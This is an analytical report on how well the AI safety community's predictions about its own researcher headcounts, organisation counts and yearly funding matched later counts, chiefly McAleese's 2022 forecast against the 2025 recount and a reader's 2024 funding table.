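# How well the AI safety community has predicted its own growth, funding and talent flows

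## What the community has predicted about itself, and how to check it

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and funders whose stated aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Its members have often published predictions about the community's future, such as how many researchers it would have, how much money it would receive, and whether it would run short of money or people. Some of these predictions come from formal grant documents, but many more come from forum posts, comments and fundraising plans. Enough target dates have passed to compare a good number of the predictions with what happened.

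### The community and its funders

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological study, traces the community to the early 2000s and to several overlapping groups interested in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. The study describes four practices that sustain the community: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Forecasting is therefore a normal activity for its members, who have made predictions about their own community as well as about AI.

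According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California did almost all AI safety work in 2014, spending $1.75 million between them. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes, and total spending was perhaps $6.6 million. The largest technical group, at MIRI, had seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one).

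Company teams have grown since then. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese, who has counted the field twice, estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, and McAleese, who had relied largely on research agendas and published output, accepted that his figures could be too low. Governments have also entered the field. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests leading AI systems before their release and advises policymakers. It has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million, over ten times the 2017 estimate of the whole field's spending in 2016.

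Three philanthropic funders appear repeatedly in the predictions. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which began as a project within the charity evaluator GiveWell and was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds in which a panel of recommenders assesses the applicants and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplies the money. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund expected that year's round to distribute $34.92 million.

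The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller. It made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The total is about as much as SFF expected to give in 2025 alone, and the average grant was roughly $42,000. The managers announced the fund's closure in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they did so partly because other grantmakers had set up large programmes in the same area, and partly because they had found other work they considered more valuable. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with a seed grant of about $1 million.

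### Why the community predicts its own size

Much of the interest in headcounts comes from the idea of neglectedness. In *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, 80,000 Hours advises people choosing a career to look for large problems that few people and resources are already dedicated to. It expects diminishing returns because the first people to work on a problem take the easiest opportunities. If this is right, the value of one more AI safety researcher depends on how many there already are. Someone about to begin a doctorate would therefore need a prediction of how many there will be when they finish, four or five years later.

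Such figures influence careers. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, opened *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* with a list of them, including a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. Leech wrote that numbers like these had helped make the case that AI safety was the best thing to work on, but argued that they were too low.

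Grantmakers need predictions because organisations take time to build. The team behind the Transformative AI Fund expects far more philanthropic money to reach the field in the coming years and thinks there are too few organisations to use it, so it plans to fund new ones now. Predicted shortages can matter too. The 2017 funding overview noted that a set of academic grants would end in 2018 and might leave a "funding cliff". It added that donors would probably be wrong to pass up good opportunities in order to save for the cliff, since other money might turn up first.

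### Extrapolations, plans and forecasts

An extrapolation extends a past trend into the future. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), for example, fits an exponential curve to past headcounts. Small errors in the growth rate compound, so a field of 100 people would reach about 430 after eight years at 20% annual growth, but about 816 at 30%. Extrapolation also doesn't account for events that break the trend, such as the arrival of a new billionaire donor or the bankruptcy of an existing one.

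The people who set a plan's target also carry it out, so they have some control over the result. That should make a plan more accurate than an outsider's guess, but they also have reasons to set the target too high or too low. An organisation that is raising money benefits from an ambitious plan, but then has to find the staff and donors to fulfil it. A funder has more reason to announce a low figure, because nobody complains if it gives away more than it announced.

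*SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimated and final totals for eleven rounds from 2019 to 2024. No total fell below the estimate, and eight exceeded it, though the 2019 round did so by only $10,000. For the main round of 2024, the fund estimated $5 million to $15 million, and the total was $19.86 million. The late 2023 round is a doubtful case. Its total of $21.29 million narrowly exceeded the estimated range, but included $9.62 million in grants that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, had organised. Without those grants, the total would have been well within the range.

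A forecast here means a stated expectation or probability about an outcome, such as the probabilities that Open Philanthropy's staff attached to their grants and later scored. Forecasters go wrong mostly by being overconfident or by wording forecasts so loosely that people can dispute whether the event happened. A single forecast is also hard to judge, because an event given a 20% chance may happen even if 20% was the right estimate. It takes a larger set of forecasts to tell a mistaken forecaster from one who was right about an unlikely event.

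The labels authors use don't reliably show which of these they are making. The 2017 funding overview has a line marked "forecast" that puts spending in 2017 at $10.5 million, up 60% in a year. The author called it "a very loose guess" and gave no probability. It was based on assumptions about how fast research centres could expand, which the author had not checked with the centres. It also left out the next round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, then a major donor to academic researchers, and a new centre under the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The forecast is a single number based largely on other people's plans, and it can only be checked by comparing it with the actual total.

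### Measuring the error

For a quantity such as staff or dollars, the simplest measure is the outcome ratio, which is the outcome divided by the prediction. If a charity predicts that it will have 40 employees in two years and ends up with 30, the outcome ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. A ratio below 1 means that the prediction was too high, and a ratio above 1 means that it was too low.

The same charity reached three quarters of its predicted size but only half of its predicted growth, because it hired 10 people instead of the expected 20. A ratio of total sizes therefore makes predictions about organisations that were already large look more accurate. Averaging the ratios can also mislead. An outcome at half the prediction (0.5) and one at double (2) are proportionally equal errors in opposite directions, but their ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the predictions were too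 low overall. The geometric mean, the square root of 0.5 × 2, is 1.

Forecasts stated as probabilities need different measures, such as calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score measures accuracy by taking the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), then averaging the squares of those differences. Lower scores are better. In the following invented example, a grantmaker makes three forecasts about a new research group.

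| Event | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group hires a director this year | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| It publishes its first report this year | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A second funder joins this year | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, so the Brier score is 0.41/3, or about 0.14. The grantmaker did better than someone who always answered 50%, who would score 0.25 whatever happened. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the forecast about the report. The grantmaker may have been too optimistic, since the probabilities add up to 1.7 expected events and only one occurred, but three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

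A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being able to tell promising grantees from weak ones. If 30% of all grantees meet their targets, a forecaster who gives every grantee a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

### Who counts as AI safety

Any total of people or money depends on a counting boundary, the rule for which people, organisations or grants count as AI safety. Suppose a university researcher works on robustness, the ability of an AI system to keep working when its inputs are noisy or someone has tampered with them, but has never used the label "AI safety". The 2017 funding overview would leave this researcher out, because its author counted only projects that described themselves as focused on AI safety or that people in the field had identified as such. McAleese's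 2022 definition would probably exclude the researcher too, because it covers work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI.

Others define the field much more broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed research, includes robustness against deliberate attack among the field's crucial areas and opposes defining the field by existential risk. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a rule that counts any project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Under that rule, our researcher might or might not qualify, depending on why they study noisy inputs. The two philosophers find the rule simple and appealing, but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

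A researcher can also be counted as a fraction of a safety researcher. Leech used robustness as the classic example of research that is partly safety work, since a system that noise can reliably break is both unsafe and less useful. Leech's model started from an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, multiplied by guesses at how much of their work was relevant, and treated each unit of that work as 80% less effective than explicit safety work. Every 1,000 relevant academics therefore count as 200 safety researchers, at a time when common estimates of the whole field were in the low hundreds or below. Leech concluded that academia contributed at least as much as the community, to an order of magnitude, but warned readers not to trust the model's averages. One commenter gave this view roughly a 30% chance of being about right. The commenter thought that the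 hardest problems need people deliberately trying to solve them, and that the community's own researchers did something like 70% of the work when weighted by value.

The choice of what to count can change a total by far more than any plausible prediction error. Leech cites a thorough annual review that found about 50 paper-sized pieces of work from the community for 2019. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a deliberately broad definition and found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, an average of 7,500 a year and about 2% of all AI research.

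If someone predicts a headcount under a narrow rule and someone else later counts under a broad one, the outcome ratio rises even if no one has been hired. A fair check applies the predictor's rule to the later count, but this is often impossible because the later counter had a different purpose. Counts can differ even for a single organisation. McAleese put the UK's AI Security Institute at 50 technical safety FTEs in 2025, while the institute reports more than 100 technical staff. The counts may have been made at different dates, and the institute also works on subjects such as cyber misuse, which may be included in only one of them.

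### Which predictions can be checked

A prediction can be checked if someone stated it publicly on a known date, it names a quantity or event that others can verify, and a later count exists. The date must refer to a specific version of the text, because forum authors revise their posts. McAleese, for example, changed the figures for several organisations after readers objected.

Many statements fail one of these tests. The Transformative AI Fund's bet that "a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive" is public and consequential, but the fund gives no amount of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimates that it will distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds, which can be checked once it has published the totals for all of them.

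These requirements exclude much of the community's thinking about its future. Funders make budgets and hiring projections they never release, and people act on expectations they never write down. Some careful work also stays private. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader that the organisation had commissioned newer headcount estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record), but that they had not been published. From knowing organisations in the field, Todd himself thought that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, were working on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

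The public record may be biased. People publish predictions partly to attract donors or recruits, and the numbers they use for their own budgets may be more cautious. Organisations that shrink or close have little reason to publish a final count, so for some of the worst misses there is probably no figure to check the prediction against.

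## Predictions of how many researchers there would be

Most people who wrote about the size of the AI safety community before 2022 gave a rough figure for the time and did not predict its future size. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, published in September 2022, contains a count, a growth rate and a date by which the field would have 1,000 technical researchers, meaning people who study AI systems themselves rather than policy or governance. McAleese counted again three years later, but comparing that count with the prediction is difficult because it covered many organisations that the first count had missed.

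### Headcounts before the prediction

McAleese collected several earlier estimates, most of them informal. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote on Twitter in 2022 that there were about ten technical groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017, which is 27% growth a year. A Vox article put the number of technical researchers at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation put it below 100 in 2021. One forum post from 2022 estimated 100 to 200, and another estimated about 150.

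Todd told McAleese that the Twitter figure was an off-the-cuff estimate that left out the latest year of growth. Todd had since settled on an estimate of 300 technical researchers for an introduction to effective altruism, but thought it was more likely too high than too low. The two figures, published in the same year, differed by a factor of three.

80,000 Hours estimated 300 people, technical and non-technical together, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. The estimate came from AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in the field. One of McAleese's readers had looked through AI Watch a few weeks before and found that many entries were missing. These included several mentors from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones, and whole organisations such as Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center.

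Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised the 80,000 Hours figure to 400, with an interval from 200 to 1,000. Hilton took the geometric mean of three estimates. For technical researchers, these were 196 from the AI Watch database, 580 from an adaptation of Gavin Leech's model of academic work, and 267 from a lightly edited version of McAleese's list, which gives a mean of about 312. The same method gives about 107 for governance and strategy. Hilton's total agrees with McAleese's partly because it uses McAleese's list.

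Hilton also warned that the increase from 300 to 400 reflected an improved estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. Taken at face value, the two published figures would have shown the field growing by a third within weeks. A revised estimate can look like growth in any comparison of headcounts made at different times.

### How McAleese built the count and the curve

McAleese listed every organisation known to work on AI safety and estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each. The best sources were staff pages and people who worked at the organisation. Where those failed, McAleese counted people who had written safety publications or used LinkedIn. The technical list had 21 named organisations and research groups, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university centre with 25 researchers, down to several groups of two. An "Other" row added 80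 independent researchers, graduate students and participants in training programmes.

The technical total was 277 and the non-technical total 86, which McAleese rounded to 300 and 100. The range for technical researchers, 99 to 558, was calculated by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. The true total would reach either end only if McAleese had erred in the same direction on nearly every organisation, so the range probably overstates the error within the list. It doesn't account for organisations missing from the list, and these omissions turned out to matter more than errors within it.

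To estimate past growth, McAleese needed the size of each organisation in earlier years and didn't have it. The post assumes instead that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero in its founding year to its 2022 size. An organisation founded in year *f* with *N* researchers in 2022 would have had

*N* × (*t* − *f*) / (2022 − *f*)

researchers in year *t*. DeepMind, for example, enters the table with 20 safety researchers and a founding year of 2012, so the formula gives it 10 in 2017. Adding up all the organisations produces a total for each year. Applied to McAleese's table, the formula gives about 40 researchers in 2017, 107 in 2020 and 137 in 2021. The total then jumps to 237 in 2022, largely because six organisations founded that year arrive at full size. The figure for 2017 is close to Todd's 30, but the one for 2020 is twice Vox's 50.

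McAleese fitted an exponential curve to these totals and estimated that they had grown by 28% a year since 2000. Extended forward, the curve rose from about 200 researchers in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028. A similar curve for the number of organisations grew by 14% a year, and McAleese predicted that the number of technical organisations would rise from 20 to 40 by 2029.

The post's conclusion instead gives 300 technical researchers in 2022 and 1,000 by 2030, which requires growth of only 16% a year. At the fitted rate of 28%, a field of 300 would pass 1,000 in 2027. McAleese doesn't explain the difference, and may have wanted a cautious round date. The two estimates for 2025 are close, with about 470 researchers on the slower path and 484 on the fitted curve.

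McAleese expected the trend to continue for three reasons: funding from effective altruists would probably keep rising, advanced AI would look more plausible and urgent as it came closer, and researchers would be able to experiment on systems more like the dangerous ones. The first reason was weakened within two months by the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor.

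### The prediction against the 2025 recount

McAleese published the recount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, on 27 September 2025. Its first version put the active technical field at 620 FTEs in 68 organisations. The old curve gave 484 FTEs, so the outcome ratio was 1.28. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events, was listed twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30 FTEs, and the published totals fell to 604 FTEs and 67 organisations, which lowered the ratio to 1.25. McAleese describes the gap as about 20%, measured as a share of the outcome rather than of the prediction.

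The field appeared to have outgrown the forecast because the forecast started too low, not because of its growth rate. A curve that reaches 484 after three years of 28% annual growth must start from about 231, well below the number of researchers McAleese had counted in 2022. Keeping the growth rate and changing only the starting point gives the following results.

| Starting point in 2022 | Technical FTEs in 2025 at 28% growth | Outcome ratio with 604 |
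|---|---|---|
| 231 (fitted curve) | 484 | 1.25 |
| 277 (total of the 2022 list) | 581 | 1.04 |
| 300 (rounded estimate) | 629 | 0.96 |

The low start seems to come from an editing oversight. After publication, McAleese revised the main list in response to readers' corrections, cutting CHAI from 30 researchers to 25 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 15 to 10. One reader objected that counting authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, would count many people twice, since most of the top authors worked at organisations already on the list. McAleese then checked six months of authors by hand and arrived at the 80 people under "Other". The table behind the growth curve kept the older numbers, including 50 for the Alignment Forum, and lacked four smaller groups that were on the main list. It adds up to 237, and these differences account for all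 40 missing researchers.

### How much of the growth was better coverage

The two lists didn't cover the same kinds of organisation equally well, so the close match between the 28% growth rate and the table above is less impressive than it looks. In the corrected 2025 table, 39 of the technical organisations have founding dates of 2022 or earlier, but only 19 of those were on the 2022 list. The other 20 already existed when McAleese made the first count, and McAleese either didn't know of them or didn't list them separately. Matching the two lists row by row divides the total as follows.

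| | Technical FTEs in the 2022 list | Active technical FTEs in the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations named in 2022 | 197 | 223 |
| "Other" (independents, students, trainees) | 80 | no such row |
| Older organisations not named in 2022 | not listed | 143 |
| Organisations new since 2022 | none | 238 |
| **Total** | **277** | **604** |

Together, the organisations McAleese named in 2022 grew by only 13% in three years. Anthropic went from 15 to 40, but others shrank or closed. New organisations accounted for most of the real growth, including the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 technical FTEs, the evaluation group METR with 31 and the interpretability company Goodfire with 29.

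The main coverage problem is the 143 FTEs at older organisations that weren't named in the 2022 count. They include 20 at MATS, 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety and 18 at Constellation, a research centre. McAleese can't have missed all 143 in 2022, because the sizes are those of 2025 and some of the people may have been under "Other". But counting them in 2025 and leaving most of them out in 2022 exaggerates the growth. If these organisations had been named in 2022 and had already been at their 2025 size, the named organisations would have had 340 researchers that year, and growth to 604 would have been 21% a year.

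A fairer test of the prediction leaves these organisations out of both counts, which gives 461 FTEs in 2025 and a ratio of 0.95. This 2025 count is slightly too low, because the old curve included independent researchers and the 2025 list has almost none. Adding between 50 and 80 of them, the two figures McAleese used in 2022, raises the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.12, so the outcome was probably within about 12% of the prediction on a like-for-like count. The second search may also have found a larger share of the new organisations than the 2022 methods would have, because McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations before checking their websites. Correcting for this would lower the ratio slightly.

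The prediction about organisations looks much less accurate, for the same reason. Reaching 40 organisations in 2029 at 14% annual growth implies about 24 in 2025, but McAleese counted 67 that year. By the standards of the later list, 39 technical organisations already existed in 2022, so the field had nearly reached the level predicted for 2029 before McAleese made the prediction. Growth of 14% a year from 39 would have led to about 58 organisations in 2025, fairly close to 67.

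Counting organisations is also more arbitrary than counting people. The 2025 table gives separate rows to Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, individual researchers counted as one FTE each. In 2022 such people would have gone under "Other" and added nothing to the number of organisations. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), by Ryan Kidd of MATS, refers to about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, while McAleese's technical and non-technical totals add up to 116.

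### The changing past

The 2025 post estimates that the number of technical researchers grew by 21% a year. The drop from the earlier estimate of 28% doesn't show that growth slowed, because McAleese also changed how the model estimates past numbers. The new version assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff, so it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, which the new table gives as its founding year. A reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI then, compared with about 50 in the new model. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and suggested going back to something like the old assumption.

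Neither assumption fits 2022, the only past year with a direct count. McAleese counted 277 technical researchers at the time. Holding the organisations in the 2025 table at constant size gives 386, while assuming each grew in a straight line from its founding gives only about 140. Real organisations seem to fall between the two, hiring quickly at first and then levelling off, as McAleese pointed out in reply to the reader. The fitted growth rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of assumption, and the drop from 28% to 21% is weak evidence of a slowdown.

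Kidd's figure is also in this range. *AI safety undervalues founders* says that deployed research talent grows by 25% a year, more slowly than mentor and trainee applications to MATS. Kidd also supplied data for McAleese's recount, so the two figures aren't fully independent. Kidd wanted the field to be 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, but at 25% a year it would be about six times larger.

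Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept going up. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 the estimate for 2016 was more than 100. The reader suggested that each new search finds people who had been working on AI safety for years without being counted. If that pattern held, the true number of technical researchers in 2025 was probably 50% to 100% above McAleese's estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese attributed the revisions to the longer list of organisations and the new model. Both explanations can be true, and the first list missed 20 older organisations, which fits the reader's explanation.

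### Objections to the recount

The most substantial criticism came from a researcher at CHAI, who argued that McAleese had counted the people working at AI safety organisations, which significantly understated the number working on AI safety. Academics may spend all their time on the subject without describing themselves as AI safety researchers or belonging to any organisation on the list. The list included few Chinese groups and left out some that explicitly use the label "AI safety". The researcher also thought the figure of 10 for CHAI was far too low and estimated 18.

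McAleese accepted the main point and considered adding an "other" row for researchers who split their time between safety and other work, which would have made the 2025 list more like the 2022 one. McAleese said the staff numbers were intuitive guesses made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

The complaint about the non-technical estimates was instead that they were too high. The table listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, but a researcher there said that only about a quarter of its work was relevant to governing very advanced AI, with the rest covering AI ethics and the humanities more broadly. The researcher expected similar overcounting at the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese offered to lower the Leverhulme estimate.

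In 2022 a reader questioned McAleese's non-technical numbers for several policy institutes, and McAleese cut the Leverhulme estimate from 10 to 5 and then to 4. The later estimate of 25 suggests that the criteria for who counted had changed more than the institute had grown. Across the non-technical list, the 12 organisations named in 2022 went from 76 FTEs to 166. Another 13 organisations, which existed in 2022 but were not on that year's list, added 128. The European AI Office, a regulator that opened in 2024, added 50.

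The reported increase in non-technical staff, from 86 to about 500, is therefore a poor measure of growth. McAleese made no separate prediction for this group, so no outcome ratio can be calculated. There was certainly some growth, though. McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar with the label "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, a count that doesn't depend on a list of organisations.

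### Papers as a second measure

Conference papers provide a similar check on the technical side. In 2026, researchers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Based on each paper's title and abstract, the model assigned it to one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities.

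| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's count of technical safety researchers roughly doubled. The conferences grew about 2.5-fold, and the share of their papers on safety grew about sixfold.

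McAleese had also predicted that if the number of researchers rose fivefold by the end of the decade, so would the number of posts or papers per year. This rested on Lotka's law, which says that the number of people who publish *X* articles is about *C* / *X*ⁿ, where *C* is the number who publish just one. McAleese found that *n* = 2.3 fitted the Alignment Forum well. With 80 people publishing one post, the formula gives about 16 publishing two and 6 publishing three. Doubling *C* doubles the number of people at every level, so total output doubles too.

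If the number of conference papers had grown at the same rate as the technical headcount, there would have been about 105 in 2025, but there were 744. The people on McAleese's list are unlikely to have become seven times as productive, so most of the new papers probably came from researchers outside the organisations he counted. The paper count included a full-text search for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The search found ties in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. It missed an estimated 10% or so of the ties to organisations, too few to change the overall result.

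This supports the CHAI researcher's objection, but it doesn't show that the community was fifteen times larger. The language model's definition of safety includes common methods for training chatbots to follow instructions, as well as robustness against deliberate attack. Many people who write such papers have no particular interest in existential risk, and the team did not score papers for relevance to it. Some of the rise may also reflect safety researchers submitting their work to conferences when they would once have posted it on a forum. The count excludes blog posts and unpublished reports. It measures how far AI safety has spread through machine learning, whereas McAleese was trying to measure a much smaller group of people who work on it full time.

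### Headcounts in 2026 and the target for 2028

No new count on the scale of McAleese's had appeared by spring 2026. In April 2026, someone who reviewed the field's hiring needs still considered the January 2023 estimate from 80,000 Hours the latest good one and asked for a 2026 figure.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, put the total at roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. In September 2025, McAleese had counted 85 technical safety FTEs at the first three of these companies.

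Six months of hiring can't explain most of that difference. About 200 of Olson's total were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15, and xAI reportedly had only two or three. Mentat points out that the column's definition of a safety role isn't known, and that the term can cover alignment research, content moderation and policy. McAleese looked only for teams working full time on technical safety and relied on published output, so the count could easily have missed someone who works on product safeguards and publishes nothing. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the estimate for the technical field from 604 to about 890.

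Counting trainees could shift the total by a similar amount. The reviewer of hiring needs expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If each spent three months of the year on research, they would amount to 500 to 625 FTEs, about as many as everyone on the 2025 technical list. McAleese's 2022 list included such participants under "Other".

The prediction of 1,000 technical researchers by 2028 was still on course at the last count. Starting from 604, the field would reach 1,000 in the spring of 2028 if it grew by 21% a year, or in the autumn of 2027 if it grew by 28%. At 16%, the rate implied by McAleese's more cautious version of the prediction, it would get there in early 2029, ahead of that version's date of 2030. A count that used Olson's figure for the companies and included the fellows would probably have passed 1,000 already.

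## Predictions of yearly spending on AI safety

In 2017, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* measured funding partly because it was "a little more objective and easier to assess" than the alternatives. But published figures for what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2024 range from $63.6 million to $168 million, so a forecast between the two could be too high or too low, depending on which figure is used.

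### The forecast for 2017

The article estimated that spending had roughly doubled in 2015, to $3.28 million, and again in 2016, to $6.56 million. It forecast $10.5 million for 2017, less than the $13.1 million that another doubling would have brought, because new academic centres might hire slowly.

The author counted money when researchers spent it, not when a funder announced it. That made part of the 2017 total predictable, because the Future of Life Institute had already awarded a large set of grants. The author assumed that the recipients would spend 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Company spending was harder to estimate. The author guessed how much time individual researchers spent on safety, partly from conversations with them, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. There were no 2017 figures for the Center for Applied Rationality,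 a training organisation that might account for more than a tenth of the field's spending.

There seems to be no later count of 2017 spending. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives about $9 million for that year, but it takes the figure from the same 2017 article, perhaps a different version. The figure therefore can't be used as an independent check on the $10.5 million forecast.

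The nearest independent estimates are for later years. McAleese cites an estimate from 80,000 Hours of about $40 million for 2019, and one from the philosopher Toby Ord of between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. If spending grew at a constant rate from 2016, these estimates imply the following totals for 2017.

| Later estimate | Implied spending in 2017 | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million in 2019 | $12.0 million | 1.14 |
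| $50 million in 2020 | $10.9 million | 1.04 |
| $10 million in 2020 | $7.3 million | 0.69 |

The forecast was therefore about the right size, but the evidence isn't good enough to score it more exactly. Spending may not have grown at a constant rate, and 80,000 Hours relied on Open Philanthropy's grants database, which records grants awarded rather than money spent and leaves out spending by companies.

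### A reader's table for 2024

A much better test comes from the comments on McAleese's post. A reader made a table of what each funding source would provide in 2024, for a total of $189 million, and noted that it did not account for uncertainty. In January 2025, McAleese added up the grants for 2024 and got $111.2 million.

| Source | Predicted | Counted | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $80m | $63.6m | 0.80 |
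| Future of Life Institute | $30m | $5m | 0.17 |
| Jaan Tallinn (counted: Survival and Flourishing Fund) | $20m | $13.2m | 0.66 |
| US National Science Foundation | $5m | $10m | 2.00 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $2m | $4m | 2.00 |
| **Sources in both tables** | **$137m** | **$95.8m** | **0.70** |
| AI companies' own research | $30m | not counted | |
| UK government taskforce | $20m | not counted | |
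| Two small donor groups | $2m | not counted separately | |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | not listed | $9.9m | |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | not listed | $3m | |
| Manifund and others | not listed | $2.5m | |
| **Total** | **$189m** | **$111.2m** | **0.59** |

The totals differ by $77.8 million. Sources that appear in both tables account for $41.2 million of that, and the other $36.6 million comes from a change in which sources were counted. For example, the reader expected AI companies to spend $30 million, close to McAleese's estimate of $32 million a year. McAleese had multiplied the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. The 2024 tally left out company spending, and nobody had shown that the companies spent less than the reader expected.

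The worst miss was the forecast for the Future of Life Institute, which accounts for $25 million of the $41.2 million. The institute had received a donation of cryptocurrency in 2021. The reader valued it at $600 million, assumed that the institute could turn half of that into cash, and spread the proceeds over ten years. This gives $30 million a year, but it assumes that the institute would give money away just because it had it. One commenter wrote in advance that the institute didn't seem to know how to spend its money and would give far less than $30 million in 2024. Another thought it might pass on about $20 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

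The doubter was right. McAleese's figure of $5 million is uncertain because the institute had not yet published its grants for the year. But the institute's grants for 2025 came to only $7.08 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of funders from the crowdfunding platform Manifund. The ratio for the four sources other than the institute is 0.85.

The reader projected from past giving that Open Philanthropy would give $80 million in 2024. McAleese counted $46 million for 2023, so the prediction required growth of 74% in a year. The count for 2024 was 38% higher than the count for 2023.

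The reader's predictions may have been accurate even for the two sources that gave twice the predicted amount. The prediction for the Long-Term Future Fund excluded money from Open Philanthropy, which had supplied roughly 40% of the fund's income in 2022. McAleese's figure of $4 million includes such money, and subtracting 40% leaves $2.4 million, close to the prediction. The National Science Foundation had announced $10 million a year for a programme to which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, and the reader may have excluded that contribution too.

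Funding announcements did not reliably predict how much money would arrive in a given year. OpenAI announced $10 million for its Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, and nearly all of it appears in the count for 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced a $10 million fund in October 2023, but only $3 million of it appears in the count for 2024, and most of the rest seems to have followed in 2025. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this seems never to have happened and that the figure is no longer on the foundation's website.

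### Other counts of the same year

McAleese's tally is the fairest comparison for the reader's table, because the reader built on McAleese's earlier figures. But the tally is probably far below the amount of money the field received.

Tallinn's giving shows why. McAleese counted the $13.2 million that went to AI safety in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, out of $19.86 million for all causes. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported $51 million in grants through all channels that year. If two thirds of that went to AI safety, as in the main round, the AI safety total was about $34 million, and the reader's figure of $20 million was too low.

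Tallinn had also publicly committed to giving a minimum amount for 2024, set at 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. That price was $2,100, so the minimum was $42 million, and Tallinn exceeded it by 21%. This target was much easier to meet than the reader's, because Tallinn controlled the giving and had promised only a minimum.

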